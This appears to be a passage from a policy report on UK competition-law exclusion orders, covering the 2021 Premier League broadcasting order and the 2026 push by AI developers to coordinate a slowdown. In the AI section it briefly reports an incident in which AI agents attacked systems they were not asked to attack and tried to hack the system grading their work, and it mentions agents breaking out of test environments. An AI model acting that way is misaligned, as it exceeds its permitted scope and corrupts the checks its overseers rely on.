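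Sky, BT, Amazon and the BBC won the Premier League broadcasting rights in 2018. The research firm Omdia valued the deal at £4.77 billion over three seasons, 11 per cent less than the previous deal, according to Digital TV Europe's *A deal with precedent in unprecedented times*. The League would normally have held the next tender in early 2021, for the three seasons from 2022–23. By then the pandemic had emptied the stadiums and other leagues were struggling to sell their rights. Germany's Bundesliga had accepted €1.1 billion a season, down from €1.16 billion. Italy's Serie A had hoped for an 18 per cent rise, but the value of its rights fell.

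The League put its first proposal to the government in December 2020. The timing helped, because the European ban, which ministers could not lift, stopped applying at the end of that month.

### What the order covered

The government announced on 13 May 2021 that it was "minded to" make the order, and gave anyone affected until 28 May to comment. The clubs had already voted unanimously to renew, as the Premier League (2021) announced the same day.

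*The Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* came into force on 7 November 2021. It lists five existing contracts. Three are for live matches: 128 a season on Sky, 52 on BT and 20 on Amazon. The fourth gives the BBC free-to-air highlights, and the fifth is Sky's "near live" package, which includes delayed and on-demand coverage of the other 180 matches.

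The order let the parties extend these contracts to the next three seasons on "the same or substantially the same terms". According to the business department, this allowed small changes, such as different fixture dates. The order probably would not have covered selling Amazon another 20 matches or giving BT a large discount.

The order lifted the Chapter I prohibition for each step of the renewal: the clubs' agreement with one another, the League's decision and its contracts with the broadcasters. Like the 2007 weapons order, it also lifted the Chapter II prohibition on abuse of dominance. The business department acknowledged that past investigations had looked only at joint selling, and that a Chapter II claim might never come or might fail, but it wanted to give the parties "maximum legal certainty". A disappointed bidder therefore could not use either prohibition to challenge the lack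 of a tender.

A retrospective clause protected anything the parties had agreed since 13 May. The order named the contracts it covered, so it had little need for a notification rule or public register, and it included neither. It was to expire two weeks after the last match of the 2024–25 season or at the end of July 2025, whichever came first. It did not mention money for other clubs.

### What the League promised in return

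The League already gave money to the rest of the English football pyramid. The three divisions immediately below the Premier League are the Championship, League One and League Two, which make up the English Football League (EFL). The National League and grassroots football are below the EFL.

On 12 March 2021 an official at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) asked the Premier League for its "final maximal" offer. The League replied in its *Letter to A Conant, DCMS* (2021) that it would maintain existing funding and add £40 million. Its chief executive, Richard Masters, warned that the clubs were suffering unprecedented losses and that the League held no reserves. Ten days later, after further talks, the League raised the extra money to £100 million in a second letter. The government evidently had some bargaining power, since the League needed its permission and was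 short of time.

The new money was to go in roughly equal shares to the National League, women's and girls' football, League One and League Two clubs, community facilities, and projects such as anti-discrimination work. But most of the package was existing funding. The League's figures for 2020–21 show where that went:

| Existing funding | 2020–21 | Three seasons at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
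| Parachute payments to clubs relegated from the Premier League | £268m | £804m |
| Solidarity payments to other EFL clubs | £110m | £330m |
| Youth development | £40m | £120m |
| Community and other good causes | £100m | £300m |
| Total | £518m | £1,554m |

About half of the £1.6 billion that ministers advertised for the football pyramid would go to clubs that had recently been in the Premier League. Ministers also spoke of a four-year guarantee starting in 2021–22, although the League had already budgeted for that season. The written agreement guarantees existing funding for only three years, from 2022–23.

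That agreement is DCMS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), which the two sides signed on 13 October, the day before Scully signed the order. It commits the League to keep up its existing funding, add the £100 million, and pay more if its overseas rights rise in value. The League's duty to publish a yearly progress report and send it to DCMS and a committee of MPs is legally binding, but its funding promises are not, so DCMS could not have gone to court if the League had failed to pay.

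The clubs lower down had some other protection. Nigel Huddleston, the sports minister, told MPs in *Premier League Domestic Broadcasting Agreements* (2021) that the League had passed a shareholder resolution confirming the funding and that contracts obliged it to deliver many of the commitments. The memorandum also required the League to renew its funding contract with the EFL on terms at least as generous, and the EFL could presumably enforce that contract itself.

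The minister could probably have made the payments a condition of the order. But Sky and the BBC could then have lost their legal protection if the League missed a payment, which would have undermined the certainty the order was meant to provide. Ministers would face the same choice if they wanted safety commitments from AI developers in exchange for an order.

The League seems to have kept its word. The Premier League's *More Than a Game* (2026) puts its investment in wider football and communities between 2022 and 2025 at £1.6 billion, although this is the League's own figure for money "committed".

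### The argument for exceptional and compelling reasons

The government's case began with the pandemic. The League told DCMS that it and its clubs would have lost about £2 billion in revenue by the end of the 2020–21 season. Clubs lower in the football pyramid had also lost their ticket income, and most of the pyramid's funding came from the League's broadcasting revenue. If a tender brought in less, those clubs would lose funding too. Huddleston described "a real prospect that some clubs and facilities could cease to exist" in *Written Ministerial Statement from the Minister for Sport and Tourism*.

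The League calculated that if its British and overseas broadcasting income both fell by 20 per cent, the rest of football would get £304 million less over three years. That was a pessimistic scenario. The Bundesliga's income had fallen by about 5 per cent, and the overseas deals the League had signed by May 2021 matched or beat the previous ones, according to FourFourTwo's *New Premier League TV deal a 'missed opportunity' to close financial gap* (2021). Huddleston said only that a drop in the value of the domestic rights was "plausible".

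Even if prices held up, a tender would have left smaller clubs waiting until 2022 to learn how much they would receive. Masters wrote that lenders wanted to know straight away, because clubs used their future payments from the League as security for loans. This is perhaps the best part of the League's case, since a club can go bust during the wait even if the tender turns out well. But the EFL had already borrowed £117.5 million for Championship clubs before the government announced its provisional decision. The League said this was because lenders had been counting on the funding to continue.

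Ministers also had to explain why the survival of football clubs was a matter of public policy. *Premier League Broadcast Rights* (Dean, 2021), the DCMS letter that told the League of the provisional decision, gives three reasons. Clubs bring jobs and social programmes to their towns, the league pyramid has cultural value as a fair system in which small clubs can rise, and the Premier League generates exports and influence abroad. All three would also hold in an ordinary year, so the "exceptional" half of the test depended on the pandemic.

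The public benefit was much less direct than in the other pandemic orders. When supermarkets shared stock information, the sharing itself helped to fill shelves. Renewing Sky's contract helped a National League club only if the Premier League passed on some of the money. The Premier League argued that its extra funding "increases still further the exceptional and compelling nature" of its proposal. On that reasoning, an industry can strengthen its legal case by offering more money, which makes the test easier for rich industries to meet than for poor ones.

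### Objections and replies

The League sought protection for its own contracts, and its clubs benefited most. An Omdia analyst called the renewal "an excellent outcome for the clubs", according to Digital TV Europe. The extra £100 million was about 2 per cent of the domestic rights' value. The request was also awkwardly timed, because in April six of the clubs had joined a breakaway European Super League and abandoned it within days. Huddleston told Parliament that the government was content that the Super League had not prompted the request.

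Julian Knight, who chaired the Commons committee on culture and sport, accepted that the League might get its deal. But he urged ministers to make "the price of approval" more help for struggling lower-league clubs, the Morning Star reported. The government did get more money, but the EFL still called the deal a "missed opportunity". It wanted a quarter of English football's pooled media revenue and an end to parachute payments, which it considered a reward for relegation. The deal kept a way of sharing money that the EFL regarded as unfair. The Championship, whose clubs had lost £600 million in two years, got none of the £20 million set aside for EFL clubs.

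The government replied that a separate review of football governance could still change how the money was shared. The memorandum likewise states that the League's commitments do not limit the government's freedom to change football's regulation. That was a reasonable answer, but ministers had given up a good opportunity to demand reform. The League admitted in its letter of 28 March that many Championship clubs had recently spent more on players' wages than they earned, a problem that can't be blamed on the pandemic.

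Rival broadcasters lost the chance to show Premier League football for three years. The streaming company DAZN had just won most of Serie A's rights, and in March its chairman said it was interested in the Premier League's, according to Front Office Sports' *Premier League Tries to Exit Media Rights Auction* (2021). Enders Analysis' *Premier League rights* noted that a renewal would spare Sky, BT and Amazon a risky auction and keep newcomers out.

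The government received 15 comments on its provisional decision, most of them supportive. Huddleston answered the other points in a letter to two committee chairs on 2 August 2021. One respondent objected to including the near-live package, and Huddleston replied that splitting up the rights could disrupt the arrangements and that nobody had indicated they might bid for that package. The business department likewise found no evidence that a tender would have changed which broadcasters held the rights. This evidence is fairly weak because the consultation lasted about two weeks and a company planning a bid has little reason to reveal its plans when there may be no tender.

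Another respondent worried that viewers would pay more. The government considered the risk low, arguing that broadcasters charge what subscribers are willing to pay, whatever the rights cost. It accepted that Sky, BT and Amazon might pay the League more than they would have in a tender, but said this was their voluntary decision. The argument about subscriptions is plausible for the existing broadcasters, but it leaves out what a new one might have charged. DCMS had itself told the League in May that new entrants could bring "cost savings for consumers". The government's main answer was to limit the renewal to three seasons.

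A third respondent asked whether the order would affect "fair dealing", the copyright exception that lets news programmes show short clips. Huddleston confirmed that it would not.

The CMA does not seem to have taken a public position on the order. When an MP asked in the second half of 2021 what assessment it had made of competition and the Premier League, a business minister replied that the CMA decides for itself what to investigate and publish, according to parliamentary records republished on the website Parallel Parliament.

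The harm the order was meant to prevent was also purely financial, and the pandemic may not have been its main cause. Enders Analysis thought that European football rights were losing value mostly because there was less competition between broadcasters, and that this was unlikely to change. If so, the order postponed a lasting fall in prices rather than protecting football from a temporary one.

The next sale gives this view some support. In 2023 the League returned to a competitive process and sold the rights for four seasons from 2025–26. Broadcast's *BBC Sport will hold highlights rights* puts the total at £6.7 billion, compared with £5.1 billion for the previous three seasons. The price per season fell slightly, from £1.7 billion to about £1.68 billion, even though the League was selling more matches.

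## The AI companies' request to coordinate in 2026

Unlike the supermarkets and the Premier League, which took their requests to British ministers, the frontier AI developers that wanted to coordinate in September 2026 went to the US government. Nobody seems to have asked for a UK exclusion order covering their coordination.

### From Amodei's essay to OpenAI's disclosure

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody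 had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He did not propose that companies stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk.

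In theory, any company could slow down by itself, but it might lose customers and investors to rivals that did not. Senior employees of several AI companies had made this point in a joint statement in July that cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They wanted governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

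Amodei's rivals replied within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also responded favourably.

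On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

In 2020 Dairy UK refused even to survey its members about surplus milk until it had legal protection. OpenAI was much less cautious, although the risk it took depends on what the three companies were doing. Comparing ways to test a model for dangerous behaviour would carry little legal risk, while discussing when to release their next models would carry far more.

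Altman said that OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" (confidence that its models were safe) without an exemption. A company can do much of that work alone, so he may not have disagreed with Amodei about whether a joint limit on speed would need permission.

### What the companies wanted to coordinate

Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluation, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements between governments. The second step combined activities that carry quite different legal risks.

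| Activity | What it would involve | Would rivals have to deal with each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators work inside each company and check its safety practices | No, each company can invite them itself |
| Safety discussions | Companies talk to each other about certain safety problems | Yes |
| Common safety standards | Companies adopt the same minimum precautions | Yes, unless a government or standards body sets them |
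| Pacing | Companies limit how fast they improve their models | Yes, unless a government sets the limits |

Anthropic committed to outside evaluation without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November, according to his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

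OpenAI's promise to do the same is probably lawful too, since a company may copy a rival's public policy if it decides to do so independently. The evaluators would still have to avoid passing commercial information between the companies. An organisation with staff inside both could reveal one company's launch plans to the other. NHS England posed the same risk in 2020 because it could have revealed one private hospital's costs to another.

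Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated between the companies "or at least" enabled them to talk. Officials would not have to attend, but the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani).

If two companies tell each other how their agents broke out of a test environment, both can fix the fault, and customers lose nothing. But the conversation could easily move on to how long the repairs will take and whether the next model will be late. Each company would then know that it can delay its own model without falling behind, even if neither has promised anything.

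Pacing is the part of the request that most resembles a cartel. Amodei wanted companies to set "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" together, and accepted that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. That is a sensible answer to the problem the employees described in July. But a company that improves its product slowly normally loses customers to its rivals, and the agreement would work by removing that risk.

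Read literally, Amodei's request for a waiver covering conversations would have let the companies discuss the dangers of moving too fast but not agree to limit their speed. He also mentioned government support for pacing, but it is unclear whether he expected a wider waiver, a law or something else.

The third step was agreements between governments, ranging from a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to joint testing of models before release. The hardest part would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei likened to Cold War caps on missiles, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Competition law is not the main obstacle here, since governments rather than companies would make the agreements.

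### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Their case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart of the Chapter I prohibition.

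The subscribers allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. If so, customers are getting less for their monthly payments. The subscribers say that rivals may not take a "shortcut" by agreeing on restraint among themselves, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. According to Stan, the complaint does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

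The complaint relies almost entirely on public evidence and cites no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's disclosure as confirmation. It also cites the July statement as evidence that coordination began before September.

It is easy to prove what the executives said but harder to prove that they agreed to anything. Musk's short post endorses Amodei's view without committing SpaceXAI to delay a model. Altman's promise to bring in evaluators is more definite, but evaluators do not necessarily slow a company down. The several weeks of joint work could be the plaintiffs' most useful evidence if a judge lets them see the companies' records. SpaceXAI was not one of the three companies Lehane mentioned.

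The plaintiffs also cite the waiver request as evidence, arguing that Amodei would not have asked for permission unless he knew that coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. They add in the complaint that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to cooperate. A cautious company that asks whether its plan is lawful can therefore create evidence against itself. If courts accept this use of the request, lawyers may advise clients to ask in private or not at all.

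The plaintiffs want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove. That loss could be hard to calculate, because they filed within a week of the alleged agreement's public announcement and would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the agreement. An injunction might matter more to the companies than damages, since it could stop them from coordinating at all.

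None of the four companies had responded to the Associated Press by 19 September. No ruling or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

### The arguments over a waiver

The Trump administration accused the companies of trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" is investors' slang for building barriers around a profitable business. The article also reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver. Either the companies asked for more in private than he had in public, or the two descriptions reflect different views of what counts as narrow.

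Amodei expected this sort of criticism. In the September essay he complained that whenever Anthropic supported regulation, people accused it of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules written in its own favour. In November he wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

The moat argument seems stronger against the plan's safety standards than against a speed limit that applied only to the leading companies. Expensive standards could burden a small developer more than Anthropic, particularly if the leading companies wrote them. The speed limit would burden the leaders instead, and smaller rivals could catch up. But the leaders might still gain from it, since they could spend less on racing each other.

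President Trump attacked the proposals on different grounds. He rejected calls for regulation, called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", and asked why the companies wanted rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. That question is somewhat at odds with the charge that the companies were protecting their profits, although Trump was talking about regulation and the moat-digging remark was about the exemption. His administration also wants American companies to stay ahead of China. Amodei responded that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, ABC News reported.

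Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected to the companies' power and told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such companies from antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. Amodei had offered government mediation, which might reassure someone with Hawley's concerns, but he had also said that the government need not take part. If officials did not attend the meetings, they could not tell whether the companies were keeping to the subject.

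Dave Karpf made a related argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and he thought it was winning the AI race. A company in the lead has a reason to favor a rule that slows everyone down, even if its fears are sincere. Amodei's best answer is the outside evaluators, who could catch a company that broke its promises but could not settle whether the companies had chosen the right pace.

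Other critics thought the talks could go ahead under better rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. So the companies may get some support for safety talks even from people who distrust their motives.

Congress may already have had a more limited exemption to consider. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to let AI companies share information about threats. As Mills describes it, the bill would not cover an agreement about how fast to develop models.

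Several lawyers thought the companies did not need an exemption for much of what they wanted. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that it offers several routes with different amounts of protection and oversight.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view. The Chamber, a business lobby group, asked them in November whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new AI capabilities deserved special treatment. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. Some thought courts could already separate genuine safety work from a cartel under the rule of reason, by weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. One suggested working through a standards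 body. Another warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anti-competitive standards.

The most common answer was that antitrust agencies should give guidance. A company can describe its plans to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge them. The Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust agency, gives advisory opinions. Both can be quicker and easier to change than a law. But a letter from the department would not stop subscribers from suing, as they did in Buist. One respondent also doubted whether today's agencies would give guidance well.

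The rule of reason may also be less helpful for pacing than for safety research. One of the Chamber's experts cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An AI company that defends a joint slowdown by saying competition makes models unsafe would be making a rather similar argument. The expert favoured guidance but did not want agencies to start trading off competition against other social goals.

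These lawyers may be right that companies can already exchange test methods and warn each other about faults. If they are, the law already allows most of what Amodei requested, as he worded it. Companies that want to agree on a slower pace have much less assurance, so a waiver still appeals to them.

The White House tried a different approach on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company can adopt these measures on its own, so they raise few antitrust problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord adopted something like Amodei's first step, but the White House was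 unlikely to help companies slow down together because it wanted them to press ahead.

In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. In September he had described the second step as coordination between companies, with government support where the law made that difficult. For that step he now wanted democratic governments and industry to "work together to govern the pace of AI". If a statute sets the speed limit, companies can obey it without making an agreement with their rivals, which largely removes the antitrust problem. A statute would also answer Karpf's complaint about who decides, provided the companies don't write it themselves.

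### The British position

The EU has no direct equivalent of the waiver Amodei wanted. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin notes that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The UK government, by contrast, could make an exclusion order.

No AI company appears to have asked for an exclusion order. One may have asked privately, since ministers took about five months to announce the Premier League's request. Neither ministers nor the CMA seems to have said publicly whether they would allow AI developers to coordinate their pace of development, and no parliamentary committee appears to have recommended an exclusion order.

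Two departments would probably be involved in a request. When the government broke up the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy in February 2023, competition policy went to the new Department for Business and Trade, and AI policy went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The technology department could negotiate safety commitments and leave a business minister to sign the order, as the culture department did for football. It could draw on the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which is part of the department.

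Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to legislate. Ministers had not published a bill by the end of 2025, and no such law appears to be in force. Companies that slow development together in the United Kingdom therefore cannot argue that they are only complying with a legal requirement.

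Ministers have also been keen to speed up AI. In January 2025 they published a plan to build more computing capacity and get more businesses and public services to use AI. A minister who made an order for a pacing agreement would have to explain how it fitted with that plan, although a serious incident could quickly change the politics.

The CMA's published work on AI has mostly focused on the dangers of too little competition. In April 2024 it warned that partnerships and investments among the largest technology companies could strengthen their existing market power. It would probably closely examine an agreement between some of the same companies, or companies they have invested in, to release new models more slowly.

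The CMA has been more flexible about environmental agreements. Since October 2023, companies have been able to ask it for informal advice on an agreement they are planning. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies address the ones it raises, it does not expect to fine them. Its guidance on these agreements does not cover AI safety, but the CMA could write similar guidance for AI developers without waiting for a minister. Customers could still claim damages, as in the pandemic.

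The companies might eventually have good reason to ask the UK government for an exclusion order, because Google DeepMind, one of the three companies in the talks that Lehane disclosed, has its headquarters in London. But an order would lift only the British bans, and the lawsuit the companies already face is in California.

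## What the orders have in common and where they differ

Ministers made 13 exclusion orders between 2006 and 2022, and as a group these vary more than the pandemic orders alone. The table combines the 2020 health orders for England and Wales, which had almost the same terms.

| Order | Trigger | Parties | Permitted activities | Prohibited information | Supervision | Duration | Retrospective effect | Prohibitions lifted |
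|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship repair, 2006 | Too little work for the dockyards | Anyone providing or receiving repairs | Agreements on maintenance and repair | None | None in the order | From April 2006, no end date | None | Chapter I |
| Guided weapons, 2007 | Need to preserve rare skills | Companies designated by contract, and firms dealing with them | Agreements and conduct, including research | None | Ministry of Defence chose the members | August 2007 to December 2011 | None | Chapters I and II |
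| Submarines, 2008 | Shrinking fleet with high fixed costs | Companies designated by contract | Agreements on design, building, upkeep and reactor removal, and joint buying | None | Ministry of Defence, through its contracts | From September 2008, no end date | None | Chapter I |
| Fuel, 2012 | Actual or threatened disruption | Government and companies in the protocol | Carrying out the protocol | Left to the protocol | Minister activates the protocol | From March 2012, no end date | None | Chapter I |
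| Groceries, March 2020 | Pandemic shortages | Retailers and suppliers, logistics firms | Rationing, sharing stock information, staff and premises | Costs and prices | Notification and public register | March to October 2020 | From 1 March 2020 | Chapter I |
| Health services, England and Wales, 2020 | Expected surge in patients | NHS bodies and private providers | Sharing capacity, dividing up work | Costs and prices, between private providers | Notification and public register | March (England) or April (Wales) 2020 to July 2021 | From 1 March 2020 | Chapter I |
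| Solent ferries, 2020 | Few passengers, risk of staff illness | Named companies | Coordinating timetables and routes, sharing staff and moorings | Costs and prices | Notification and public register | March 2020 to July 2021 | From 16 March 2020 | Chapter I |
| Dairy, 2020 | Surplus milk | Farmers, processors and traders, logistics firms | Sharing capacity, temporary production cuts | Costs and prices | Notification and public register | May to August 2020 | From 1 April 2020 | Chapter I |
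| Groceries, December 2020 | Feared shortages from the virus and Brexit | Retailers and suppliers | As in March, plus information on ports | Costs and prices | Notification and public register | January to March 2021 | From 17 December 2020 | Chapter I |
| Football, 2021 | Pandemic losses, feared fall in the value of rights | League, clubs and named broadcasters | Renewing five contracts without a tender | None | None in the order, but a separate agreement required yearly reports | November 2021 to June 2025 | From 13 May 2021 | Chapters I and II |
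| Carbon dioxide, 2021 | Main producer stopped production | Named producer and three distributors | Price talks for 13 days, managing shortages | Costs and prices, except in the price talks | Notification and public register | November 2021 to January 2022 | From 30 September 2021 | Chapter I |
| Health services, England, 2022 | Likely effects of coronavirus on patients | NHS bodies and private providers | As in 2020 | Costs and prices, between private providers | Notification and public register | 9 to 31 March 2022 | From 7 December 2021 | Chapter I |

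### What the Act requires and what is only practice

The minister chose most of the terms in the table. Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 to the Competition Act 1998 does not require an emergency, a time limit, a public register or a ban on sharing prices.

None of the first four orders had a register, but all nine made since March 2020 did, except the football order.

Seven orders ban companies from sharing cost or price information with each other, and the carbon dioxide order bans it except during the 13 days of price talks. Ministers seem to have imposed the ban unless the companies needed to discuss money to solve the problem. The gas companies had to find a price that would keep a factory open, the Premier League wanted to keep its existing price, and the submarine companies were supposed to find savings by comparing costs.

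The gas companies may not have needed all of that freedom. CF Fertilisers' *Notice to the Secretary of State* reports that the company agreed to negotiate separately with each distributor. Separate negotiations would rarely break the ban, although the order would also have let the distributors compare their terms.

Retrospective clauses also date from 2020. The defence and fuel orders had none, and every order since has had one. The first clauses were included because companies had started cooperating before the law was ready. Later, in the last four orders, the clause let ministers observe the usual 21-day wait and still protect companies in the meantime. The 2022 health order was in force for only 23 days, but it also covered the previous 92.

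Only five of the 13 exclusion orders had a fixed end date when the minister signed them. Four of the 2020 orders ran until ministers ended them, and the defence and fuel orders were open-ended. Of the defence and fuel orders, ministers appear to have revoked only the weapons order.

Even the word "temporary" can be misleading. As sports minister, Huddleston (2021) told two committee chairs that the football order was "a temporary measure in response to the pandemic". It lasted more than three and a half years, and the supposedly indefinite weapons order lasted less than a year longer.

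Short orders are convenient for departments, which can cite the brief duration to justify not preparing a full impact assessment. The defence and fuel orders all had full assessments, but none of the later orders seems to have had one. The football order ran for years and covered contracts worth about £5 billion, but it received a lighter assessment than the order on warship repairs because the test counted only direct costs to business. The business department, BEIS, estimated that the order would directly save about £1 million in tendering costs over three seasons. It did not count anything the broadcasters might overpay for the rights.

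A more consistent safeguard is that orders usually protect an agreement only if it restricts competition in the market with the problem. The defence, fuel, groceries, health and carbon dioxide orders all contain this condition. The football order does not, but it named the contracts it covered.

A minister could leave out all these safeguards without breaching the text of paragraph 7. A court could still ask whether a reasonable minister could have found the reasons exceptional and compelling, and an unlimited exclusion would probably be harder to defend than a narrow one.

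### What ministers have treated as exceptional

Since 2020, ministers have made orders in response to sudden events. The pandemic was at least part of the reason for eight orders, and a rise in gas prices led to the carbon dioxide order. But some earlier orders did not follow a sudden shock.

The submarine order dealt with a decline that had lasted almost two decades. According to the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform, the country launched no submarines between 1998 and 2007, and a Commons committee had warned in 2006 that the skills base was at a critical level. The Ministry of Defence also argued that Britain could not buy nuclear submarines abroad and operate them independently. The case was exceptional because the industry had a single customer and suppliers that were hard to replace.

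Ministers can also make an order before the event happens. The fuel order covered disruptions that might never come, and the December groceries order was partly about the end of the Brexit transition period, a date known months in advance. Ministers have therefore not treated "exceptional" as meaning sudden or unforeseen.

Ministers have been more cautious with civilian industries, however. All three orders based on a lasting feature of an industry were for defence. The fuel order comes closest to a civilian equivalent, since a country that depends on road fuel is always vulnerable to a blockade or a shortage of drivers, but its main permission applies only when supplies are disrupted or under threat. Ministers justified the football order by the pandemic rather than by a lasting feature of the industry.

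The dairy order allowed production cuts only because the surplus was expected to pass. European competition law has sometimes taken almost the opposite approach to crisis cartels, in which competitors agree to get through a slump together, often by closing factories. The European Commission used the European version of the section 9 exemption to approve joint capacity cuts by synthetic fibre producers in 1984 and by Dutch brickmakers in 1994. Both industries had lasting overcapacity, which helped their case because a brief fall in demand may correct itself without an agreement.

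The British pattern is still weak evidence of where the legal limit lies. There are only 13 orders, and no court seems to have ruled on whether any of them met the test. Ministers also rarely publicise requests they refuse. The orders show what ministers have accepted so far, but a minister might accept a lasting problem in a civilian industry as grounds for an order if someone made a good enough case.

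### What they have treated as compelling

The most common reason for the orders is continuity of supply, which accounts for eight of them: fuel, carbon dioxide, ferries, two for groceries and three for health services. The three defence orders were made for national security, though they were also meant to preserve the ability to supply and repair equipment. The dairy and football orders were made for other reasons.

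Dairy farmers had too much milk, but the government argued that keeping farms in business would prevent a shortage later. By that reasoning, "protecting supply" can include letting producers cut output.

The football order does not fit the supply explanation. Viewers would probably have been able to watch the Premier League whichever broadcasters won a tender. Ministers wanted to protect the clubs and the league system itself. If protecting the supply of lower-league football were reason enough for an order, the same argument would cover almost any struggling business, and the requirement that reasons be "compelling" would exclude very little.

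Ministers therefore accept that an institution's survival can be a compelling reason. In every well-documented case, they cited harm to people outside the agreement, such as patients, islanders, shoppers or supporters of small clubs, as well as the parties' own losses. Several of the feared harms would also have been hard to reverse. A submarine yard cannot quickly replace engineers who have left, and a bankrupt football club may not come back.

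Ministers have accepted quite uncertain forecasts of the harms the orders were meant to prevent. So far they have never based an order on the danger of the companies' own product, which is the main reason AI developers give for slowing down.

### Do companies need an order?

Some of the cooperation might have been lawful even without an order. The CMA's 2020 guidance suggested that much emergency cooperation would meet the section 9 conditions, and according to the *Competition Law Journal* article on the groceries order, the order's main value was sparing companies from having to assess whether their cooperation met those conditions. On this view, an order often serves to reassure companies, which ministers should be able to do without setting the law aside.

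The football order is perhaps the clearest example of reassurance, because BEIS wanted to rule out even claims that might never be made, including one that the renewal would shut out other broadcasters.

Other lawyers saw a more serious risk. Browne Jacobson's *Covid 19 relaxed competition law for healthcare companies* warned that sharing staff or facilities, or even discussing how to divide local services, could be anti-competitive. A hospital that thinks it has a good defence may still refuse to help a competitor if being wrong could mean a fine. Dairy UK's refusal to run a survey without legal protection suggests this worry can stop even fairly harmless cooperation.

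But companies have often started coordinating without an order, relying on a ministerial promise or even an official's email. They seem to want official backing before they take a legal risk, but will not always wait for legislation. That backing is valuable largely because a minister can later make a retrospective order that removes the risk of damages claims, which a statement from the CMA cannot do.

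An order also gives companies less certainty than they might hope. Freeths (2020), a law firm, told businesses there was no "free pass" from competition law during the pandemic, and St John's Chambers (2020) stressed that the Chapter I prohibition still applied to anything outside an order's terms. Companies therefore have to keep checking their conduct against the order's wording, which can be difficult, as the pasta example shows.

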